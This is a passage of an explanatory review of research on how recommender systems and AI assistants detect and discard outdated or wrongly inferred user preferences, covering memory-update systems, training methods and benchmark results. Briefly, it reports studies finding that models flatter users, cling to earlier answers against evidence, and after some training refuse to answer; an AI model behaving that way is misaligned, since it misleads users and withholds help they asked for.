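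Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, address the problem of recommending what someone has just bought. They work at Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Tmall, and describe the end of a want after a purchase as "interest exit." Their system predicts which products a user will click on, based on the user's past clicks and purchases. After a purchase, it reduces the influence of earlier clicks on similar products by multiplying their weight by m:

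m = 1 − a × σ(k × (α − t/c))

Here a is the similarity between the click and the purchase, from 0 to 1. The number of days since the purchase is t, and c is the predicted number of days until the user buys that kind of product again. The parameters α and k control when the interest returns and how suddenly. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user buys tissues and the system expects the next purchase in 30 days. If a is 1, α is 0.8 and k is 10, the user's earlier clicks on tissues have almost no weight on the first day, 5% of their original weight after 15 days, 50% after 24 days and 88% after 30 days. The system therefore sets the interest aside and brings it back shortly before the user is likely to need more tissues, whereas forgetting at a fixed rate would only keep weakening it.

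The system learns these intervals from past purchases. If a user has bought a product only once, the system uses the average interval for that kind of product or the time since the purchase, whichever is longer. It predicted intervals of 15 to 30 days for products such as tissues and over 300 days for products such as refrigerators. The refrigerator estimate probably depends heavily on those averages, because the data covered only five months.

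Dai and colleagues tested their system on Tmall's records and on 1% of its live traffic. They compared it with a fixed waiting period after each purchase, several newer recommendation models, including HSTU, and the site's existing system. "Repeats" are recommendations for the kind of product the user bought most recently, made sooner than people usually buy it again. The last three columns show changes from the existing system.

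| System | Repeats | Clicks | Sales | "Already purchased" as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 15.5% | – | – | – |
| Fixed waiting period | 7.7% | −0.2% | −0.3% | −31.9% |
| HSTU | 15.2% | +0.8% | +0.4% | +11.0% |
| Dai and colleagues' system | 4.1% | +1.1% | +0.9% | −74.5% |

The fixed waiting period halved repeats but slightly reduced clicks and sales, probably because it also hid products that people wanted to buy again. In another test, the researchers replaced the gradual return of an interest with an abrupt cut-off. Repeats stayed at about 4%, but the system became worse at ranking products for each user because it didn't account for people who were starting to look for a replacement.

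These results show that a system can stop acting on satisfied wants sooner without losing sales overall, but the measures are somewhat biased towards the new system. The gains are in clicks and sales for complementary products, so they may not show whether people bought fewer of the products that the system held back. The definition of a repeat also relies on typical buying intervals, much as the system does, so a useful recommendation of a second refrigerator to a landlord who needs one would count as a repeat.

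HSTU's results show that engagement can be a misleading measure of how well a system serves its users. A company that looked only at clicks and sales would have concluded that HSTU served users better than the existing system, even though "already purchased" made up a larger share of their complaints. OpenAI may face a similar problem in judging its assistant. It says in explaining its approach to the Model Spec that it is committed to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but it still needs a way to measure that benefit.

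Complaints are a better measure when people can see the mistake. Shoppers know they have already bought a refrigerator, so they can object when the site shows them another. A user who doesn't notice that steakhouses are missing from the recommendations won't complain, and the company may count those recommendations as a success.

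## Repairing what the assistant has concluded or stored

Users can't object when an assistant leaves out restaurants they never see, but they can reject one it suggests. Suppose an assistant has concluded that a user is vegetarian and wants to eat near the office, so it suggests the vegetarian café next door. If the user says "no, not there", the reply shows that something is wrong, but the assistant could be mistaken about the diet, the distance or both.

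### Finding the faulty interpretation

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a method called Loci for working out which conclusion is at fault. It treats each conclusion as an interpretation of something the user said, which allows some possible goals and excludes others. After a rejection, it calculates how probable each remaining goal is:

belief in goal x = prior probability of x × L₁(x) × L₂(x) × ... / Z

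Lᵢ(x) is ρ if interpretation i allows goal x, and (1 − ρ) × q if it excludes x. Here ρ is how far the assistant trusted the interpretation beforehand, and q is the chance of making that particular mistake if the user wanted x. The rejected goal gets a belief of zero, and Z makes the other beliefs add up to one. Each interpretation then gets a score:

score of interpretation i = total belief in the goals that i excludes

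Each interpretation's score is the probability that it ruled out what the user wanted. Loci compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps its interpretations and carries on. If it is above the upper threshold, the assistant removes the highest-scoring interpretation without asking. If it is between the two, the assistant asks the user.

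Suppose three restaurants remain after the user rejects the café, and all three were equally likely beforehand. A steakhouse and a burger bar are near the office, but the first interpretation (vegetarian) excludes them. The third is a vegetarian restaurant across town, which the second interpretation (near the office) excludes. If the assistant trusted both interpretations equally, it assigns each restaurant a belief of 1/3, so the scores are 2/3 for the diet and 1/3 for the distance. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the assistant asks whether the user is vegetarian.

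If the user says yes, only the restaurant across town is left to explain the rejection. The score for the distance rises to 1, and the assistant drops that interpretation without asking another question. If the user says no, the wrong diet already explains the rejection, so the score for the distance should fall to zero. But in their experiments, Morosini and colleagues did not update the beliefs after a "no", so the distance would keep its score of 1/3 and the assistant would ask about that too.

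The scores don't have to add up to 100%, because more than one interpretation can be wrong. If the list also included a steakhouse across town, which both interpretations exclude, the scores would be 68% and 36% with ρ at 0.9 and q at 1.

Loci assumes that the user has one fixed goal from a finite list of candidates. Suppose the user is vegetarian, wants to eat nearby, and rejected the café only because of its stairs. Both interpretations are right, but they score 2/3 and 1/3 because no restaurant on the list satisfies both. When the user confirms the diet, the assistant becomes certain that the distance preference was a mistake and drops a true belief without asking. A "none of these" candidate, like the one in the earlier stairs example, would make this error less likely. The method also assumes that users answer its checks correctly, and it can mistake a change of mind for an old misreading.

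### How well Loci works

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of Twenty Questions, in which an assistant identifies a hidden animal, food, object or place by asking yes-or-no questions. They introduced errors by making the assistant apply an answer to a different question from the one it had asked. For failed games, the table shows how often each method ranked a wrong interpretation first. The best competing method, "Counting", assumes a single error and ranks first the interpretation whose removal would allow the most new candidates.

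| Method | Exactly one error | 10% chance of error per turn | 50% chance of error per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loci | 71.9% | 50.9% | 74.4% |
| Counting | 73.7% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| Random order | 29.6% | 25.6% | 54.9% |

Loci has a clear advantage only when errors are common. At the highest error rate, about half of all interpretations in a failed game were wrong, so even a random choice was right more than half the time. An assistant that rarely misreads its user would do about as well by counting.

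The researchers then had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play both the assistant and the user in its own words, so that misreadings arose naturally. In each of the four subject areas, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best competing method to recover from a wrong guess. Asking the model to find its own mistakes worked badly. If the assistant checked every suspected mistake with the user, it needed 21.2 extra turns when the model ranked them and 12.5 when Loci did. The model may have misjudged its interpretations for the same reasons it got them wrong in the first place, though a stronger model might diagnose itself better.

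The best response to a suspect interpretation depended on the task. The table gives the average number of extra turns, counting each question, check and wrong guess as one turn. The bird game has 200 possible species, and the bookings are requests for hotels, restaurants and attractions.

| Response after a failure | Twenty Questions, own words | Birds | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use both thresholds | 8.1 | 20.5 | 2.6 |
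| Always ask | 12.0 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Always remove | 11.1 | 217.0 | 2.1 |
| Start again | 41.8 | 428.4 | 3.2 |

Removing every suspect conclusion took the least effort for bookings but worked very badly in the bird game. In the bookings test, an assistant that had discarded "in the east" could ask which area the user wanted and get a reliable answer. In the bird game, it had to narrow down 200 species again while the researchers kept introducing errors. Restaurant preferences are more like the bookings, because users can state their diet in a sentence.

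### Judging old entries when new evidence arrives

Loci runs after a visible failure. CUPMem, the memory system that Chao and colleagues built alongside their STALE test, is designed to prevent such failures by reviewing its notes whenever the user says something new. It files each note under one of ten areas of life, such as health, work or transport, and under a narrower heading within that area.

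Suppose the notes include "cycles to work" and the user mentions a broken leg. CUPMem proceeds in four steps:

1. It extracts the new fact and files it under health.
2. It looks for old notes that the fact could affect. It searches the same area, other areas that a language model expects an injury to affect, such as transport, and a limited selection of the remaining notes.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old note, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current situation as unknown.
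4. When the user next asks for something, the assistant relies only on active notes. It treats stale ones as history and does not fall back on an old belief where the current situation is unknown.

Unlike a truth maintenance system, CUPMem can find connections that nobody recorded, because its second step uses the language model's general knowledge. The "unknown" status lets it retract a belief without replacing it.

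With CUPMem, GPT-4o mini's score on STALE rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system correctly answered about 90% of direct questions about an old belief and more than 75% of questions that took the old belief for granted. But on ordinary requests, such as planning a commute, it acted on the new situation in only 32% of cases when the change concerned the same attribute and 43% when it concerned a linked one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on those requests without a memory system, though it is a much stronger model.

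Because STALE doesn't penalize over-retirement, these scores can't show how many true beliefs CUPMem's reviews discard.

### Checking the reply as well as the notes

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer an explanation for the poor results on ordinary requests. A reply can depend on an old belief without mentioning it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may still suit Seattle. A checker that extracts the reply's claims and compares them with memory will miss the error if the user's home city isn't in the list. In Sun and He's tests, such checkers found 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions when the question asked about the old belief or took it for granted, but only 6% to 38% when the request was open-ended.

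Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed about the user and checks the draft reply against each change. It counts something as changed only if it has a quotation supporting the old state and a later one supporting the new state. It can then rewrite the draft, correct the user's assumption, or answer and ask the user to confirm. In the vegetarian example, this check could reveal that a list of lunch places contains no steakhouses even though the user now eats meat.

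StateAuditor scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. A control system with the same evidence and the same number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from how StateAuditor establishes changes. These figures aren't comparable with CUPMem's 68.0%, because a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the replies in these tests. The method brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

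### Following the consequences

When an assistant retires a belief, it also has to deal with what it concluded from that belief. PACMI, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe as a truth maintenance system for notes in ordinary language, does this by following recorded links. Each link says that one note supports another or that a decision used it. Every note has one of four statuses, which change as follows when new evidence arrives:

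| Status | When a note gets it | Example after "I eat meat now" |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing has affected it | "Works near the station" |
| Needs verification | A note that supported it has changed | "Avoids steakhouses" |
| Historical only | It used a note that has changed | "Chose the vegetarian café for Friday lunches" |
| Superseded | New evidence replaces it directly | "Is vegetarian" |

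PACMI keeps every note and ranks them mainly by their similarity to the user's question, then adjusts the ranking by status. For questions about the present, an active note gains 0.12 points and a superseded one loses 0.22. For questions about the past, superseded notes gain 0.12 instead. Finally, PACMI checks the question itself for outdated assumptions.

PACMI's statuses are cruder than the justifications in a truth maintenance system. If the assistant had linked the belief about leather-free shoes to both the diet and the user's own request, PACMI would mark it as needing verification when the diet changed, because its rule ignores any remaining support. This does little harm if the assistant asks the user, but any decision that used the belief would be marked as history.

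Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six old notes, one new fact and three questions. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the next-best system, an adaptation of the A-mem memory system. An adaptation of CUPMem scored 80%, but it left out the original's search for affected notes. PACMI's entire lead over the adapted A-mem came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the adapted A-mem 71%.

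The cascade contributed less to this than the final check did. PACMI's accuracy fell to 83% without the check, while removing the cascade raised its errors from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The cascade contributed less partly because, in this small test, the assistant saw at most five notes for each question, nearly always including the new fact, and could often work out the consequences itself. The statuses might matter more with hundreds of notes.

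Two features of the test favour PACMI. The researchers supplied the links between notes, which a real assistant would have to record itself. Every note linked to an outdated one really was affected, so the test could not show whether a cascade would also reach notes it shouldn't.

### How many links an assistant needs

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems in a simulation. An assistant received 24 facts about a supply chain, six of them false, and stored yes-or-no conclusions drawn from them. Later conclusions built on earlier ones. The researchers then corrected the false facts.

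Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction. Many still held because they rested on rules such as "A or B", where B was still true. Discarding every dependent conclusion would have removed about three sound ones for each wrong one. Chae and colleagues avoid that loss by working out each affected conclusion again from the current facts, so an unnecessary link between a fact and a conclusion only adds computation.

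The assistant also didn't need a complete set of links. In one version, a language model linked each conclusion only to the notes that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of randomly chosen links led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

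This is because the model nearly always recorded what the paper calls a certificate, a set of facts sufficient to guarantee the conclusion. The user's request for leather-free shoes is a certificate. As long as that request stands, the assistant can change its mind about the user's diet without reconsidering the shoes. Chae and colleagues proved that such links keep every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts if the assistant reasons correctly and uses all the relevant facts when it works out a conclusion again.

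This suggests that a language model could record the links PACMI needs, but the simulation made that easier because it gave the model the exact rule behind each conclusion. Most conclusions about users have no such rule. Even three unrelated requests for vegetarian recipes don't prove that the user is vegetarian, so the assistant would have to keep links to all three.

### Letting recent behaviour outweigh old behaviour

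A system can also avoid deciding which belief was wrong and let new behaviour gradually outweigh old behaviour. Preference-Aware Memory Update, the system from Sun and colleagues that tracks tone and reply length, combines two averages after each turn:

estimate = λ × average of the last W turns + (1 − λ) × running average

running average = β × previous running average + (1 − β) × latest value

Suppose a user has long preferred short replies (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) and then starts to want detailed ones (0.7). With W = 3, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the system's estimate of this preference is 0.31 after one turn and 0.52 after three. The system turns this estimate into a label, so its instruction to the model changes from "brief" to "moderate".

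Averaging across turns suits a taste that varies by degree, where being slightly wrong for a few turns does little harm, but it handles false inferences poorly. If the user says "Those recipes were for a guest," the assistant should drop the belief at once, but an average counts the remark as only one more turn. Averaging can also give a result halfway between vegetarian and not, which makes no sense for a diet.

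A more basic flaw is that the system estimates the user's preferred length and density of information from the assistant's own replies. A short reply then counts as evidence that the user likes short replies, much as a filtered restaurant list seems to confirm the filter.

Adding the system to four existing memory systems improved their answers to questions about long conversations, especially questions about time. But the scores measured how closely an answer's wording matched a reference answer, which is weak evidence of whether the style suited the user. In three of the four systems, a style description that the researchers froze after five turns produced about half of the gain on questions about time. The direct evidence on changing preferences comes from a single five-turn conversation, in which human raters' average score for how well the replies suited the user rose from 2.2 to 4.5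 out of 5.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who decides | What it keeps as history | What happens to dependent entries | What a mistaken deletion costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loci | A formula, or the user when the formula is unsure | The conversation | Nothing, as it scores each interpretation separately | Extra questions, from one or two to hundreds |
| CUPMem | A language model, when new evidence arrives | Old notes, marked as stale | A language model searches for them | The assistant ignores a true belief, perhaps until the user repeats it |
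| PACMI | A language model for direct conflicts, then fixed rules | Every note, with its status | The system follows recorded links | The note ranks lower but remains available |
| Preference-Aware Memory Update | A formula | A running average | Nothing, as it tracks each preference separately | A few replies in the wrong style |

Only Loci regularly consults the user before removing something. CUPMem and PACMI can retire a belief without telling the user, which is acceptable for a taste in restaurants but not for a nut allergy. Loci's thresholds would not protect the belief about the allergy either, because Morosini and colleagues chose them to minimize the number of turns, and by that measure a wrong guess is no worse than a question.

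If an assistant keeps the old notes it retires, it can restore any it retired by mistake. In Wang and colleagues' test, a system that rewrote old notes in place answered 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them. The history must also be accurate. CUPMem's "stale" status covers both beliefs that have gone out of date and beliefs that were never true, so an assistant could retire a false inference and still treat it as something that was once true of the user. PACMI's software has a separate status for contradicted notes, but the experiments did not use it.

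CUPMem's search for dependent entries can discover that a broken leg affects a commute, but it may also retire notes because of a loose association. PACMI's recorded links are easier to check but miss any dependency that nobody recorded. An assistant could use the links first, then ask the user about any other entries the search finds.

The harm from a mistaken deletion depends on whether the user will notice it in time to correct it. If an assistant recommending restaurants wrongly deletes its belief that a user is vegetarian, the user will see steakhouses and can say so immediately. Wrongly keeping the belief is harder to fix, because a meat-eater may never notice that steakhouses are missing. With an allergy, the first sign of a mistaken deletion could be an allergic reaction.

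### Storing fewer inferences

An assistant does not have to repair conclusions it never stored, but some memory systems save guesses readily. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated memories, found that the LangMem system had added notes, such as "the user is likely interested in cycling", that matched no statement it had received. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT also wrote almost all of the memories without a detected request.

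In Chae and colleagues' simulation, the assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly after the researchers corrected a false fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory. When they removed the conclusion without replacing it, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The assistant didn't need the stored conclusion because it could work out the answer from the facts.

Repeatedly rewriting conclusions introduces new errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of storing an AI agent's problem-solving experience. Agents that kept the raw records scored 76.6, while those that kept rewriting a summary scored 43.2. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so small mistakes accumulated. The tasks were puzzles and agent benchmarks rather than conversations about a user's tastes, but a user profile that a model keeps revising could deteriorate in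 the same way.

Raw records have drawbacks too. They take longer to read, they contain more personal information than a short note, and the assistant can draw the same wrong conclusion from them again. The assistant also has to wait until the user asks for something to look for changes, whereas CUPMem does much of that work in advance.

It therefore makes sense for an assistant to store what the user said, whom it concerned and any later correction, but few of its own guesses about the user's tastes. It can infer those tastes again when a request depends on them, and it can save an inference as a lasting preference once the user has confirmed it.

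## Training models to let go of a wrong goal

A memory system can mark a belief as retired, but the model still has to act on the change. CUPMem's low scores on ordinary requests suggest that the model often doesn't. Researchers have therefore also trained models to act on such changes, adjusting their weights to make good replies more likely.

### Matched cases

A model can score perfectly by always dropping its old belief about the user's goal if the user has changed their mind in every training example, or by always keeping that belief if the user never has. The training data therefore needs *matched cases*, in which the same remark should lead the model to drop a goal in one conversation but keep it in another.

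Suppose a user writes "Add lamb to tonight's order." In one conversation, the user is vegetarian and has mentioned that their brother is visiting, so the assistant should keep its belief that the user doesn't eat meat. In the other, the user gave up meat for January and it is now February, so the assistant should drop that belief. If half the examples are of each kind, a model that always keeps or always drops the belief scores 50%, and it has to use the context to do better.

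*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used trivia questions to test what happens when models are trained only to resist persuasion or only to accept it. Two small models argued about each answer and wrote several alternative replies at every turn. The researchers scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and in the turns that followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring alternatives. Some models trained only on examples of resisting a wrong argument, some only on examples of accepting a right one, and some on equal numbers of both. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B did on new arguments after each kind of training.

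| Training | Kept a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer for the correct one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance almost eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. It didn't improve resistance in this model, possibly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Two smaller models became more resistant but accepted right answers only about a third as often as before.

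The balanced training may not carry over to users' goals. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the probability one balanced model gave each answer predicted almost perfectly whether it would switch. Switching on that basis is sensible for trivia, but an assistant that has seen twenty vegetarian orders might find "I'm not vegetarian" improbable and reject it, even though the user knows better than the assistant.

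*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the preferences of synthetic users, who like or dislike each of four film genres. A first batch of ratings establishes these tastes, and a second reverses some, confirms others and leaves the rest out. The system, also called WASP, keeps a compact numerical summary of the user and generates a small set of extra model weights from it. After the second batch, it correctly predicted users' reactions to new films for 100% of reversed tastes and 99.7% of those left out. A version that did not update its summary scored 1% on reversed tastes but 99.3% on confirmed and omitted ones, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test without reversals.

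These cases are only partly matched. Whenever the second batch covered a genre, both ratings for that genre reflected the user's current taste, so two contrary ratings always meant that the user's taste had changed. If a user made two steakhouse bookings for a client, an assistant trained this way might treat them as proof that the user eats meat.

### Learning which task is in force

Chen and colleagues built matched cases into Intent-OPSD, the training method they published in September 2026 with their Intent-Eval benchmark. OPSD stands for "on-policy self-distillation", which means that a model learns to match another copy of itself, using answers it wrote during training. In the example of the chef who buys onions, it works as follows:

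1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives one message that states only the task in force. If the user has rejected the suggestion of two bags, the message says four bags. If the user has accepted it, the message says two.
2. The copy in training, the student, receives the whole conversation, including the suggestion, the user's decision and the student's own earlier replies. It then writes a final answer.
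3. At each step of that answer, both copies assign probabilities to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. After training, the student answers from the conversation alone.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L(v) = (1/T) × Σ JS(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

Here v is the version of the conversation, T is the number of tokens in the student's answer, and the sum runs over those tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The total loss averages L(v) over the four versions of each task (never raised, clarified, rejected and accepted).

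Suppose the user has rejected two bags, and the student is about to write the number of bags. If the student gives "2" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives them 2% and 98%, the divergence is about 0.23. If training lowers the student's probability for "2" to 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.015. When the user has accepted the change, the same suggestion trains the student to raise its probability for "2" instead.

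Chen and colleagues assembled 500 candidates for each of four kinds of task, checked the data, and kept the tasks the teacher could solve in both original and changed forms. This left 201 to 455 tasks for each model and kind of task. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the student to reproduce the teacher's correct answers to the same tasks. The table gives the average percentage of test problems solved by four open models with 7 to 26 billion parameters.

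| Version of the conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD | Gain from Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raised | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 13.3 |
| Clarified | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 12.8 |
| Accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 | 10.0 |
| Rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 40.3 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 10.8 |

The average gain of 10.81 points is substantial, but the models gained most when the user never suggested a change, so much of what they learned was how to put together a task that arrives in pieces. The harm from a rejected suggestion grew from about 15 points to about 21, compared with the uninterrupted conversation. Intent-OPSD's clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came after accepted changes, where it gained 10 points and ordinary fine-tuning gained 2.

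The gains also varied by task, averaging 21.5 points for software tools, 12 for database queries, 8 for maths and 2 for coding. Some of the gain on tools may come from the models learning to give the final answer in the required form, since ordinary fine-tuning raised one model's score on uninterrupted tool tasks from 40% to 85%.

In one case, training raised Qwen3-8B's maths score from 54% to 64% after accepted changes but lowered it from 38% to 23% after rejected ones. Matched cases remove the reward for always switching to the newest value, but they don't guarantee that a small model will learn to distinguish accepted changes from rejected ones. When users suggested and rejected four changes in a row, the four models averaged 27% before training, 35% with Intent-OPSD and 39% with ordinary fine-tuning.

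The method also depends on someone knowing which task is current. Chen and colleagues knew because they had written the task changes themselves. For natural conversations, they propose extracting the current requirements from the dialogue and having people review ambiguous cases.

### Keeping notes up to date

An assistant with long-term memory often has only its notes to work from. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) measured the effect of this with 78 questions about facts that changed during a conversation, such as where someone lives. Models answered either with all the relevant sessions in front of them or from only a note of at most 300 characters, which they rewrote after reading each session. GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the sessions and 77% with the note. GPT-4.1 mini scored 82% and 63%.

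In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini and 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48. It stayed at 28% even when the note could be 24 times longer.

Patel attributes the gap to a failure to update facts, but some of it may come from losing them entirely. GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved, so the fact was missing from its note. A control group of questions about unchanged facts, like the one in HorizonBench, would have separated the two problems.

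Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 artificial histories of six to eight sessions. In one, the user settles in Chicago, later mentions being in Atlanta now, and finally asks which city they live in. The reward was:

reward = current + λ × stale

"Current" is 1 if the answer contains the present value and 0 otherwise. "Stale" is −1 if the answer asserts an old value and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

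The average reward on the artificial histories rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training stopped after 175 steps because nearly every attempt succeeded, which left no better attempts to learn from. On 78 questions about realistic conversations, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 16.7%. That is six more correct answers from a single training run, so chance could explain part of the gain. Most of the skill did not transfer, perhaps because changes appeared as plain statements in the artificial histories, while people in the realistic conversations often implied or paraphrased them.

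The reported run did not use the penalty for old values. The scoring only checked that an answer included the current value, so "Chicago or Atlanta" would have earned full reward. Every training history also contained a real change, so a model could succeed by always adopting the latest value. To teach it when to keep the old one, the histories would need remarks that don't signal a change, such as "My sister's in Atlanta now."

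### Imitating an ideal reasoner

The histories in Supersede state the new fact outright, but an assistant often has to infer a user's preferences from their choices. Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to do this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, latest version January 2026). They used the kind of flight recommendations on which Gemma 2 had failed to improve in 2024.

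Each simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers compared the models with an ideal reasoner, which starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It chose the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

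Most untrained models gained little from the extra evidence. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved more, from 45% to 58%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models in two ways. One used conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other, Bayesian teaching, used the ideal reasoner's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows the final-round accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, which was trained only on flights.

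| Task | Untrained | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the ideal reasoner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. The ideal reasoner's guesses were probably better training examples because they followed from the user's choices so far. An assistant that always knows the right flight recommends it even in the first round, when nothing the user has done could have revealed it. Such examples can't teach a model how much to conclude from limited evidence.

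The researchers also tested the models with 500 people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The trained models improved over the rounds. The untrained models started well, since many people want cheap flights, but did not improve. Every method was less accurate with these people than with simulated users because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined why the two kinds of training differ. Gemma's recommendations matched the ideal reasoner's 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after training on the right answers. The researchers estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and calculated what it should have recommended given those beliefs. These calculated recommendations matched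 the ideal reasoner's 86% of the time for the first model and 78% for the second, so the model trained on the right answers had evidently learned more about the user than it acted on. Similarly, an assistant can work out that a user eats meat and still leave steakhouses out of its recommendations.

In Bayesian teaching, the user's preferences never change, which seriously limits its use for retiring goals. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to the trained models' accuracy. Ignoring order is correct for a fixed preference but not for one that can change. A natural next step, which neither study tried, would be to train models to imitate an ideal reasoner that allows for a hazard rate, so that they could learn to give old evidence less weight.

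### Rewards that work against retirement

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which reply is better. *Position* (2026) argues that judgements based on a single session reward models for agreeing with users and accepting their framing, even when this makes longer-term outcomes worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warns that optimizing for immediate satisfaction could push models towards appeasing users.

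Rewarding agreement encourages a model to give up a wrong belief when the user says "I'm not vegetarian", but it does nothing about a wrong belief the user hasn't noticed. Asking "Are you still vegetarian?" might even lower the response's rating, since the question delays help with today's lunch and most of its benefit comes in later conversations.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) provides some evidence that approval and reliability can diverge. It compared assistants with different personas and found that the "objective" one was the most resistant to abandoning correct answers under pressure. It concludes that such an assistant may differ from the ones users approve of. But users did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the ordinary assistant, so they weren't simply rewarding flattery.

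Rewarding a model for consistency with its earlier replies would be a more direct obstacle to dropping a wrong goal. Models already tend to stand by their own answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that they kept an initial choice despite contrary evidence. It attributes this to a drive for self-consistency, not to the influence of earlier answers in general. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that placing a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question, even without an instruction to agree with itself.

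Neither study shows that a reward for consistency caused this tendency, but such a reward would probably strengthen it. An assistant that had written "since you're vegetarian" would get more reward by continuing to act on that belief. Intent-OPSD avoids the problem because its teacher never receives the earlier replies, so the student gains nothing by agreeing with them.

### Goals that were false from the start

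None of these studies trained a model to give up something it had wrongly inferred about a user. Intent-OPSD and Supersede start from facts or requirements the user stated, and the film and flight experiments start from preferences the simulated user really had.

Intent-OPSD could be adapted to false inferences. The student would receive a conversation in which the user asks for three vegetarian recipes, the assistant writes "since you're vegetarian", and the user later remarks that their guest loved the food. The user then asks where to have lunch. The teacher would receive only the lunch request and a note that the user has no known dietary restrictions. In the matched case, the user would say early on that neither they nor their guest eats meat, then make the same remark about the guest, and the teacher's note would include the user's diet.

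Researchers can write such examples for simulated users because they decide what those users want, but they would have to find out what real users want. Users' corrections would provide some of this information, but only about mistakes the users had noticed, so a model trained on corrections might never learn to question a filter hidden from the user. Asking a sample of users to check the assistant's inferences would give a more representative set of examples.

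Records of behaviour are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* traced 1,554 lasting patterns in real users' engagement and classed 13% as diminishing. But a person may stop engaging with cookery videos because they have lost interest, or because the site has stopped showing those videos. Xie and colleagues also trained WASP on real Amazon reviews in the order people wrote them. Updating its summary of each user made its generated reviews slightly closer in wording to the real ones, but that similarity can't show whether WASP had dropped a wrong belief about a user.

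Training over months also needs situations where a later reply depends on whether the assistant dropped or kept a belief. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes simulated users who could provide them. About 10% never change their preferences, and the others reveal their changes with varying openness. After each change, at least three sessions give the user a reason to return to the subject, because otherwise none of the assistant's replies would depend on the change.

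## Reading and rewriting the goal inside the model

*Goal retargeting* means finding where a model represents the goal it is pursuing and writing a different goal there, which is more direct than training. If this worked, a developer could replace the goal "find this user vegetarian food" as soon as they knew it was wrong, without waiting for contrary evidence to outweigh the recipe requests. They could also check whether a goal was still active after the assistant said it had dropped the goal.

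### Pointing a search at a new target

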